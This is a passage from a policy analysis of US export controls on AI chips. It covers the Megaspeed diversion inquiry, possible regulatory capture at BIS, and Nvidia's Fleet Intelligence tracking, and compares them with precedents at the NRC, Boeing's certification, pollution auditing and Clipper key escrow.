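In a joint statement on 17 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring for diverted chips found suspicious activity. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. This is the departments' own account, but sworn testimony supports the early start. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026) highlights a passage in which Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told Congress that Nvidia knew in late 2024 that Commerce was running post-shipment checks on Megaspeed.

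Nvidia has given two dates for when it stopped selling to Megaspeed. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson who dated the block to June 2025, as the two departments did. Teter could not recall a block in June. He testified that he ordered one in October, after an Nvidia team failed to complete a physical check at a Malaysian site, according to *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026). If October is right, Nvidia could have kept selling to Megaspeed for about four months after BIS agents visited the company. Nvidia also does not automatically tell server makers when it blocks a buyer, so Megaspeed could still have ordered complete servers from them.

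Meanwhile, Nvidia was trying to learn about the investigation. Teter said that in the spring or summer of 2025 he heard that a Megaspeed attorney had met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to discuss Singapore's inquiry. He understood that senior colleagues wanted him to find out what was going on. Teter said under oath that he spoke about Megaspeed with Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS, and then shared those conversations with Megaspeed's lawyers. The committee chairmen suspect that Nvidia was acting on Megaspeed's behalf, but Teter said he was acting in Nvidia's interests.

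The account of a second approach, to Kessler's staff, rests on unnamed sources. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, an online timeline that labels allegations as such, summarises a New York Times report about it. According to that report, Teter emailed BIS officials in August 2025 to say that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The officials declined to meet him and forwarded the emails. Hours later Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce officials deny that Kessler told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered in their work, according to the Taiwanese news report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026). Teter has denied trying to intimidate anyone.

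The joint statement confirms that the case moved to the Justice Department after the June inspection, but gives no date or reason. Unnamed sources say the transfer happened later in 2025 at Justice's request, and that Commerce paused its own work. The Taiwanese article instead attributes the transfer to Teter's emails. If Justice made the request on its own initiative, the emails may have had nothing to do with it.

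Singapore, which was running its own investigation, asked the US for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance". Its police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) adds that Singapore was still investigating Megaspeed and six other people and had agreed to continue talks with Washington. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, that Huang left in August 2025, and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate internally.

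Congress took up the case in November 2026, after reports of an affair between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, whom some US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then faulted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. When reporters asked President Trump about Lutnick, he replied, "He might have delayed it." A Commerce spokesperson said the department had followed proper procedure and was enforcing its rules aggressively.

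On 23 November BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its register of foreign buyers that need a licence for US goods. BIS will refuse them licences by default. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't state that any occurred.

### The December hearings and the charges

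House members questioned Jensen Huang behind closed doors on 1 December and Teter on 2 December, and Huang testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In a prepared statement, Huang wrote that Megaspeed had not diverted chips "to the best of my knowledge". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that by the end of the first session Huang had accepted that some Nvidia chips had reached China. Huang did not say that Megaspeed had sent them. Teter also told the House that he knew of no diversion by Megaspeed.

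The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026) describes Nvidia's review of Megaspeed three years earlier. The review found nothing of concern, although Megaspeed had no reported revenue and its ownership had passed to an apparent shell company days before. Nvidia denies that it allowed anyone to evade export controls and points out that BIS never sent it an "is informed" letter. BIS uses these letters to tell a supplier that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer, without having to put that customer on a public list.

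That defence raises the question of why BIS, which had suspected Megaspeed since 2024 and could have sent a letter at any time, did not do so. Meeks has asked why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its concerns. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, has told Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed and requested a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. Lutnick is due to appear before Scott's committee on 17 December.

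On 8 December prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen. They say he used his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military. The indictment also names two men whom prosecutors first charged in March. One, a co-founder of a large US server maker, is awaiting trial. The other is a fugitive, as is Shao. No court has yet tested the allegations about Megaspeed.

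### Testing the facts for capture

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, proving capture requires showing that BIS turned away from its purpose and that Nvidia worked to make that happen. Four episodes could be signs of capture, but each also has an ordinary explanation.

| Episode | Ordinary explanation | What would point to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler talks to Teter about Megaspeed | A supplier that has received a request for records asks the head of the agency what is happening | Kessler revealed details of the investigation or promised an outcome |
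| The case moves to Justice | Only Justice can prosecute, and prosecutors often ask a regulator to stand aside | Someone arranged the move to help Nvidia, or Justice then let the case lie |
| BIS lists Megaspeed 17 months after inspecting it | An early listing could have warned suspects before prosecutors were ready | Another department proposed the listing earlier and Commerce stalled it to protect sales |
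| Nvidia comments on draft licence terms for China | An agency consults the companies that will have to comply | BIS dropped a check it thought necessary because Nvidia or its customers objected |

The Kessler conversations are the most worrying of the documented facts. A supplier under scrutiny had access to the head of the agency, and what it learned reached the lawyers of the company under investigation. Officers from both governments had interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive in June, so the company already knew of their interest, and confirming that a case existed would have told it little. Naming the suspect shipments or witnesses would have been much more serious. Published accounts of the testimony do not establish what Kessler disclosed.

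If the unnamed sources are right, the staff's response is evidence against capture of the agency by Nvidia. The officials refused a meeting and reported the approach to their superior, Kessler, who told them to follow the rules. An agency under Nvidia's control would more likely have accepted the meeting. A sceptic could reply that Kessler wrote his instruction only after his staff had created a written record.

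The criminal charges make it harder to argue that the transfer buried the case. Prosecutors first charged members of the alleged smuggling network in March 2026. The scandal around Jensen Huang and the New York Times report on Commerce's handling of the case came eight months later, in November, and the December charges tied the network to the company. But a successful prosecution would not explain why BIS left its own tools unused in the meantime. Criminal cases can take years, while an "is informed" letter to Nvidia could have stopped direct sales to Megaspeed within days.

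The delay in listing Megaspeed is harder to judge. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury can add a company by majority vote, so in principle Lutnick could not have protected Megaspeed alone. But Commerce chairs the committee and writes the rule, and Bessent complained that "Commerce has the pen". The committee's votes are not public. The listing came two weeks after the New York Times reported on how Commerce had handled the inquiry, which suggests that publicity hastened it, but either neglect or favouritism could explain the earlier delay.

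The fourth episode concerns Nvidia's H200, an older chip that Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy. Kessler shared draft security conditions with Teter, who collected comments from buyers including ByteDance and Alibaba and sent their proposed changes to the government. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked Teter about a reported Nvidia proposal to apply some customer-screening requirements only to purchases of $1 billion or more. Teter could not recall the final threshold but argued that closer checks on smaller users might have led cloud companies to reject the terms.

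Alibaba, which the Pentagon counts as a Chinese military company, could comment on the checks that would apply to it. Agencies routinely consult industry, and a licence condition that no buyer accepts has no effect, but a threshold that shifts after a company's private request is one of the signs of capture described earlier. Someone with access to both Kessler's first draft and the issued licences could check whether that happened. Teter could not recall whether the licences required follow-up inspections.

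The president could also have influenced the inquiry. Trump lobbied Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang, who had lost his job for 11 days over the scandal. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026) reports that Trump told the New York Post he would pardon Huang if necessary, but did not expect to have to. In late 2025 Nvidia raised its donation to Trump's White House ballroom from $5 million to $25 million. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, has asked whether the gift influenced later approvals of chip sales to China. There is no public evidence that the president intervened in the Megaspeed inquiry, but the investigators at both departments work for people he appointed, and they knew or could guess what he hoped they would find.

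On the public evidence, Nvidia sought influence and had unusual access, but nobody has shown that BIS changed course as a result. The records that Scott has told Commerce to keep could partly settle whether it did. The most useful would be any notes of Kessler's calls with Teter, the request from Justice, and any record of when listing Megaspeed was first proposed.

### Conflicts that remain whatever the inquiry finds

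Even if the records clear everyone, BIS will still sit in a department whose main business is helping American companies to sell. The International Trade Administration, which promotes exports, reports to the same Secretary. In July 2025 Trump also ordered Commerce to set up a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems, including the chips. The Secretary may therefore have to approve an investigation of a buyer soon after announcing a large sale to it. Under the Chip Security Act, the Secretary would also decide which checks buyers face.

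The government has also tried to take a share of the revenue from chip sales to China. In 2025 the administration expected 15% of Nvidia's revenue from the H20, a chip it designed for the Chinese market. Teter testified that Nvidia declined to pay unless the law required it, and that it paid nothing on the small number of H20s it shipped. In January 2026 Trump instead imposed a 25% import tariff on certain advanced chips, including the H200. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why he chose an import tariff. The tariff raises money from a sale to China only if the chips enter the United States on their way from the factory in Taiwan.

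A rough calculation shows how large the incentive could become. Suppose that each of the 879,000 AI chips that BIS had approved for sale to China was subject to the tariff and had a customs value of $30,000, which is an assumed price:

tariff revenue = 879,000 × $30,000 × 25% ≈ $6.6 billion

That is about 30 times the budget increase that BIS sought for 2027. The money would go to the Treasury, so BIS officials would gain nothing directly from approving a licence, but their superiors could point to several billion dollars of revenue that depended on those approvals. The sum is small so far because Nvidia shipped relatively few H200s before shipments stopped. Nvidia is not forecasting any data-centre revenue from China, partly because Beijing has put up its own obstacles. The tariff would matter again if the trade resumed.

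BIS is also short of staff. At a House hearing on 14 July 2026, Kessler defended a request for an extra $215 million and called his enforcement unit overburdened, according to Legis1. The shortage is worst abroad. As of 2023, the agency had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, a region that includes every country where BIS has now blacklisted a Megaspeed company. An officer with that territory must rely on host governments for access and on sellers for information. Nvidia could see which customers its server makers supplied, and its own team had failed to complete a check in Malaysia. But Teter testified that Nvidia did not tell the US government when it put Megaspeed on its no-sell list.

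More money could reduce this dependence, the easiest of the three problems to solve, but would not change whom the head of BIS reports to.

### A remedy from 1974: splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress has separated a promoter from a regulator before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging the new industry and licensing its plants. In 1961 the commissioners moved the licensing staff into a separate branch, but both branches still reported to them.

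The arrangement failed most visibly over emergency cooling, the systems that flood a reactor core with water if a pipe breaks. The AEC issued interim standards for these systems in 1971, but public hearings that began the next year revealed that some of the government's own experts doubted the evidence behind them. The regulators also had trouble getting the research they needed. The AEC's reactor-development division, which promoted nuclear power, controlled the safety research budget and cared more about a new type of reactor, so it could fund other experiments without having to overrule the regulators.

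The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. Its research, development and weapons work went to a new agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and its licensing and inspection work went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress gave the NRC its own research office and five commissioners with staggered five-year terms. No more than three commissioners could belong to one party, and the president could remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

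These changes removed the formal conflict of interest. NRC commissioners did not have to answer to Congress for weak reactor sales, and they could commission an experiment without asking the people who built reactors. Commissioners from the minority party could also read the files and dissent in public, which a lone under secretary in a cabinet department has little reason to do.

They did not produce a vigilant regulator at once. Much of the NRC's staff came from the AEC and brought its habits with them. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny found that the NRC was too preoccupied with licensing plants to pay enough attention to safety. A valve similar to the one that stuck open at Three Mile Island had stuck open two years earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but the operators at Three Mile Island had not been warned.

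In 2001, the NRC suspected cracks in reactors of Davis-Besse's type and considered ordering the plant to shut down early. It let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced the decision. By then the agency had no duty to promote nuclear power, but it still weighed the company's costs against a danger it could not yet prove.

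Presidents also kept influence over the NRC. The commission took over the licensing of nuclear exports, and in 1980 its commissioners voted unanimously against sending uranium fuel to India's Tarapur plant. President Carter overruled them for foreign policy reasons, as a 1978 law allowed. The House voted to stop the shipment, but the Senate narrowly let it proceed. Although the NRC was overruled, everyone could see who had made the decision. The commissioners' protection from dismissal has proved less reliable. In June 2025 Trump removed one of them, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause.

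Congress could split Commerce in the same way, by moving BIS into an independent commission and leaving export promotion at Commerce. The head of export control would then no longer report to the commerce secretary, whose job includes promoting exports, and a president who wanted a suspect buyer left alone might have to overrule the commission openly. The split would not stop the Treasury from collecting the chip tariff or add inspectors in Southeast Asia.

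A split also would not have prevented Teter from telephoning the head of the agency. Congress could address that more directly with a narrower rule requiring BIS officials to log every contact with a company about an open investigation and give the log to the inspector general. The NRC already restricts private contact between its commissioners and the parties to a contested licensing case, and requires any forbidden message to be put on the record. Under a logging rule, Kessler would have had to record his contacts with Teter, so the account of them would not have depended on either man's memory.

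## Nvidia's own tracking: the manufacturer as operator

BIS relies on sellers for information about where chips have gone. Nvidia, the largest seller, was late to start tracking its chips but now runs its own system. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and, as quoted by Fortune, that buyers "monitor themselves very carefully". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips inside. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), a commentary that contrasts the two statements, argues that Nvidia grew by selling to anyone without needing to know where its chips ended up. At the same hearing, Tim Scott asked whether companies with such sensitive technology could be trusted "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking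 Committee*).

### What Fleet Intelligence measures and who sees the data

Fleet Intelligence began as maintenance software. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service that customers install to spot overheating, wasted power and failing parts. It is free to use.

A data centre's own staff install the tool's software agent on each machine that contains GPUs. According to its documentation (Nvidia, 2026), the agent monitors the GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory and utilisation; the machine's processor, disk and network use; and the drivers and software containers on the machine. The agent sends its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. PC Gamer, citing Reuters, reported that the delay-based location estimate is rough but could indicate a country.

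Customers see their own machines on a dashboard and can download reports. Nvidia says the tool lets them verify the identity and location of their chips "for BIS audits", which suggests that BIS sees what a customer presents rather than a live feed. BIS can also demand records directly from Nvidia, as it did in the Megaspeed case.

Nvidia receives data from every customer showing how hard the customer's chips are working, as well as where they are. It can use this information to guess when a customer will need more chips. A landmark server that only timed signed replies would not collect usage data. Nvidia also has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service, so it may be competing with some of the companies it monitors.

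The agent is read-only, so it cannot slow or stop a chip or change its settings. Its utilisation figures do not show what a chip is computing. It also cannot find chips on machines where the agent isn't installed. If a smuggler moves a server to Shenzhen and wipes the disk, Nvidia will receive no data from it. The missing data is useful evidence only if Nvidia knows that the chip should be reporting.

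The November 2026 requirement gives Nvidia that knowledge only for foreign cloud companies. It would have applied to Megaspeed, but it does not apply to foreign banks, universities or factories that run their own chips, or to front companies posing as them. The tool's coverage is also small compared with the number of chips smuggled. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Fleet Intelligence covers somewhat more than 100,000 chips worldwide, and most of those presumably belong to customers with nothing to hide.

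Buyers may accept tracking if it helps them get chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told an interviewer that the new US rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers. But he said his company would adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if promising to use it helped win approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

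### Nvidia's share of the six powers

| Power | Who holds it under Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|
| Setting the rules | Nvidia decides which customers must use the tool; BIS decides where chips may go |
| Holding the keys | Nvidia, whose root of trust certifies the chips' signing keys |
| Taking the measurements | The customer runs the agent; Nvidia runs the servers that check signatures and estimate location |
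| Keeping the records | Nvidia, with copies in the customer's reports |
| Judging violations | Nvidia when it decides whether to keep selling; BIS under the law |
| Imposing penalties | Nvidia can refuse further sales; BIS can fine; the Justice Department can prosecute |

Nvidia therefore has a part in all six. Avellar and Grunewald's plan gave the chip maker the keys, servers and records but left the rules and penalties to the government. Nvidia now also sets rules for its customers, because it has made its own tool compulsory. Congress was pressing it to do something similar, so this is weak evidence of entrenchment. But Nvidia turned an optional maintenance service into a condition of business in less than a year, without needing a new law.

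The company has added some internal checks. Its board has set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee, and a new chief compliance officer will report to both Huang and the directors. An officer who found that a large customer's chips had stopped reporting could therefore take the matter to the directors even if the chief executive preferred not to know. But the directors answer to shareholders, who gain from sales to any customer until someone proves a violation. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

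### Back doors, kill switches and the H20

Nvidia's August 2025 post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* objects to stronger controls mainly on security grounds. Nvidia's chips run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, and the post argues that anyone who stole the secret behind a hidden kill switch, or found a flaw in the design, could disable them. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious weaknesses. It also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a customer's car.

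The argument is strong against a kill switch and much weaker against a location check. A server that has a chip sign a random number gains no power to stop the chip. Someone who broke into that server could falsify timings and read the log, but the hospital's scanner would keep working. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that it doesn't want kill switches either and that the bill forbids them, but the June draft only declines to require them.

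Nvidia also distinguished hardware controls from "optional software features, controlled by the user", which it said it had always supported. Fleet Intelligence fitted that description when it came out, but it no longer does for a cloud company in Singapore, which has to install the agent to keep buying. The software is still read-only and its code is public, so it is consistent with Nvidia's objection to hidden switches, but Nvidia can less easily appeal to the user's consent.

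The post appeared in English and Chinese because Nvidia was also defending itself in Beijing. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned the company over the H20 chip. According to Tom's Hardware, the regulator was worried about "tracking and positioning" features. It demanded documents about an alleged back door. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* describes the company's denial as categorical.

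The regulator published no technical evidence with its summons. It cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips, and American experts who had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. Supporters of tracking in Washington had made such claims to show that a mandate was practical, and the regulator treated them as grounds for suspicion. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the regulator had a reason to raise the alarm whether or not its concern was sincere.

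### Why a foreign buyer may distrust an honest manufacturer

A buyer in Malaysia or the Gulf could fully believe Nvidia's denial and still hesitate, because it covers only the chips as they are now. Nvidia writes and signs the chips' firmware, and a later update could add new functions. The buyer therefore has to consider what the US government could require of Nvidia in the future.

The American government could require a lot of Nvidia. BIS can attach conditions to export licences. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid warrant or order can make an American cloud provider hand over data it controls, even if the servers are abroad, and courts can sometimes forbid the company to tell its customer. It is debatable whether the Act would cover Fleet Intelligence's records, but BIS has its own power to ask for export records.

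The government can also act without the manufacturer. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in shipments they thought likely to reach China. The trackers were meant to catch smugglers, and police use similar methods against drug traffickers. But the report appeared about a week after Nvidia said publicly that its products contained no spyware, and a customer who found a tracker in a crate of servers would care little whether Nvidia or a customs officer had put it there.

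Suppose Malaysia and the US are in a tariff dispute, and a cloud company in Johor runs Nvidia's agent on 10,000 chips. American negotiators would benefit from knowing that the chips are running at 95% of capacity and that the company will soon need more. Nvidia might never share that information, but the company has no way to check.

Publishing the agent's code helps with part of this problem. A customer can read the code, record a sample of what the agent would send, and compare the two. But customers cannot inspect Nvidia's servers or the chip's firmware in this way. A buyer would get more protection from a system that never collected utilisation data, or from one that let somebody outside the US see the same location results as BIS.

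### The dispute over feasibility

Nvidia is also the main source of expertise on what its chips can do, which gives it influence over any rule that depends on feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, who cosponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review that in private technical discussions Nvidia's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it.

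Foster has an interest in the answer, and an engineer's remark in a meeting is not a company's position. The two statements could also both be true. Fairly simple software can roughly check that a chip is in Singapore and not in Shanghai, but it is harder to prove location in a way that withstands a determined smuggler with a laboratory. An association that represents many chip companies also has to consider members whose products are less advanced than Nvidia's.

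Independent evidence supports Foster on the modest version. IAPS concluded in 2024 that software-only delay checks looked feasible and relatively cheap, and outside experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with Foster that the technology was readily available. Nvidia then deployed a version that is now in wide use, so it can no longer be called untested.

An article in Tech Policy Press argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, partly because a location means little by itself. A GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company, or it might be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with Chinese ties. This does limit what location data can prove, since a smuggler can leave the chips where they are and rent them to a Chinese customer over the internet. But the BIS rule on remote access deals with renting separately.

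Industry advice can also make a rule too strict. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* (2026), by ASF and GeoComply, urges Congress to pass the bill. GeoComply, a Canadian company best known for locating online gamblers, also sells such a service, and its *Location verification for export controls* invites companies to book a demonstration. A vendor gains from a mandate and frequent checks, just as a chip maker gains from loose checks. To judge their competing advice, BIS would need a few engineers of its own, with test chips and permission to try to fool the system.

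### CSET's comparison of ways to find a chip

The most useful outside assessment so far comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five kinds of location verification: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory-management tools, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates from the networks a chip connects to, and timed pings to trusted servers.

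The researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. The researchers recommend that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets all four. That would be stricter than the June draft of the Chip Security Act, which also accepts a company's own certified report.

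The researchers then compared the two methods that had passed in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it should detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Because this result held across so many scenarios, it is unlikely to come from one wrong assumption. The simulations still depend on their assumptions, though, and nobody knows how many smuggled chips there are to find. Feldgoise also said pings had serious limitations and wanted inspectors to follow up on suspicious results.

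It matters who runs the landmark servers, because a ping passes CSET's test only if the servers are trustworthy. A cheaper method loses its advantage if BIS has to send inspectors to confirm the servers' results. Cost is also a poor reason to leave the servers with Nvidia. Even Avellar and Grunewald's high estimate for running them is less than 6% of the budget increase that BIS has requested. The agency could pay another organisation to run the servers and spend most of the new money on inspectors.

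Fleet Intelligence falls between two of CSET's categories because it is an inventory tool that also measures delay. BIS could reasonably use it to generate leads, but treating a clean Nvidia report as proof would mean trusting both the customer who installed the agent and the company that sold the chips.

### Delegated checking at Boeing

American aviation shows what can happen when a regulator lets a manufacturer's staff do the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft, and the law has long let it appoint people in industry to approve designs on its behalf. For decades the FAA appointed these people individually, and at Boeing they dealt directly with FAA engineers. In 2009 Boeing moved to a newer system, Organization Designation Authorization, under which the FAA authorised the company to run a checking unit.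 Boeing chose the unit's members, who reported to Boeing managers. By the late 2010s about 45 FAA staff oversaw the unit's roughly 1,500 Boeing employees.

The 737 MAX went through this system. Its new software, MCAS, could push the nose down automatically based on a single sensor. Faulty sensor signals triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

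The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to judge it. Boeing had spread the relevant information over many documents and had not kept the FAA properly informed as the software's role grew. The House Transportation Committee found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation. The pilot called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

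The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own experts on other safety questions after Boeing objected. Delegation was therefore only part of the failure, because the FAA already deferred to Boeing when it made the company responsible for much of the evidence.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each new member of a large manufacturer's checking unit and assign its own advisers to them. It must also examine the assumptions behind critical design features before it delegates their approval. Supervisors who interfere with unit members can face civil penalties, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information. An expert panel that the Act created reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against unit members but had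 not removed them, because it still influenced their pay and who would be furloughed first.

Like the FAA, BIS is short of staff and depends on the manufacturer's data. An Nvidia engineer who notices that an important customer's chips have stopped reporting would have the same worries as a Boeing engineer with a bad test result. In some respects the chip case is worse. Boeing's employees had a legal duty to the FAA when they acted for it, while those who run Fleet Intelligence work only for Nvidia. A bad checking system could also seem successful for years, because a smuggled chip goes on working in another country, whereas a dangerous aircraft sooner or later crashes and investigators recover the wreckage.

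The FAA could also take its powers back. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX and had its own inspectors issue them instead. It began to return part of that authority only in September 2025. BIS could not take over Fleet Intelligence in the same way, because BIS has neither the servers nor the records, and the keys depend on Nvidia's root of trust. If Congress wants to rely on a manufacturer, it should require the manufacturer to support location checks from servers that someone else runs, so that BIS can change operators without replacing the chips.

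Chip verification can be better designed than the MAX's certification was, because an outsider can run it. Few people outside Boeing could have judged the MAX's flight controls, so the FAA turned to Boeing's engineers. Timing a signed reply is simple by comparison, and any competent network company can do it once the chipmaker has put the signing function in the firmware. The manufacturer's expertise is a good reason to involve it in building the system, but not in deciding whether its customers have passed.

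### Outside auditors: who picks and who pays

An outside auditor could run the landmark servers, keep its own log and visit sites that had stopped replying. Whether it would report bad news depends heavily on who hired it. The best evidence comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India, where factories used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit even when the true figures were higher.

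The researchers changed the auditors' incentives for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed rate from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also tied pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from random assignment alone. The results still suggest that an auditor's independence depends on practical arrangements that a regulator can copy.

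Nvidia has already agreed to hire outside auditors for another purpose. It is one of six companies with voluntary commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) of 29 September 2026. The companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire the auditors, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

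As the dates stand, the companies will choose their auditors before they know what standard the auditors will apply. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, as the factories in Gujarat did. Nvidia could ask its auditor to examine Fleet Intelligence and test whether staff had altered records or ignored chips that stopped reporting, but the reported commitments do not require it to. If Nvidia chose both the auditor and the question, a clean report would be of some use to its directors but of little use to BIS.

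A better arrangement for chips would have BIS accredit several auditors, assign them by lottery, and rotate them every few years. The money could come from a levy on exports, so that no auditor would depend on one customer's goodwill. Using the high estimate for servers, and assuming exports of one million chips a year:

levy per chip = $12.5 million ÷ 1,000,000 = $12.50

The levy would be about 0.04% of the price of a $30,000 chip. Site visits would add to the cost, but the levy could rise tenfold and still be a minor expense. BIS would have to repeat some of the auditors' checks, because a firm with a guaranteed fee may get careless even if nobody is bribing it.

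Accreditation by BIS would not satisfy every foreign buyer, because the agency would only be replacing one American representative with another. Host countries can also refuse to let auditors in. For years China did not let the US accounting regulator inspect Chinese firms that audited companies listed in New York. It allowed inspections in 2022, after Congress passed a law that threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. A country that buys AI chips might agree more readily if it could nominate some of the accredited auditors. BIS and the host government could each reject a candidate, and both would receive the same raw timings.

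## Who holds the keys: the Clipper chip and the internet's root key

Several parties can receive the same timings, but a signing key is harder to share, because anyone with a complete copy can use it alone. Two earlier systems divided custody of their keys to address this problem. In 1993 the US government proposed Clipper, the encryption chip that Nvidia cited in its case against kill switches, and split the spare key to each chip between two federal agencies. Hardly anyone bought Clipper phones. The domain name system has relied on a root key since 2010, and ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, has shared control of it from the start. The 21 current key holders come from 17 countries.

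### How Clipper's escrow worked

Encryption that the police cannot break makes a wiretap useless. In February 1993, as AT&T was preparing to sell a device that encrypted ordinary phone calls, the FBI's director sent out a paper on that device and on the government's alternative, a chip called Clipper (Sessions, 1993). The Clinton administration announced Clipper two months later. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed the chip to encrypt calls strongly while leaving the government a way in. It relied on key escrow, in which third parties keep a copy of a key and hand it over only on agreed conditions.

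Each chip had its own secret key, an 80-bit number, which the government split into two parts of the same length. One agent received a random number. The other received the result of comparing that number with the key, bit by bit. With four bits instead of 80, it looks like this:

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Chip's key | 1 0 1 1 |
| Agent A's part (random) | 0 1 1 0 |
| Agent B's part (1 wherever the two rows above differ) | 1 1 0 1 |

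Comparing the two parts in the same way recovers the key. Someone with only one part learns nothing about the key, because every possible key still fits some value of the other part.

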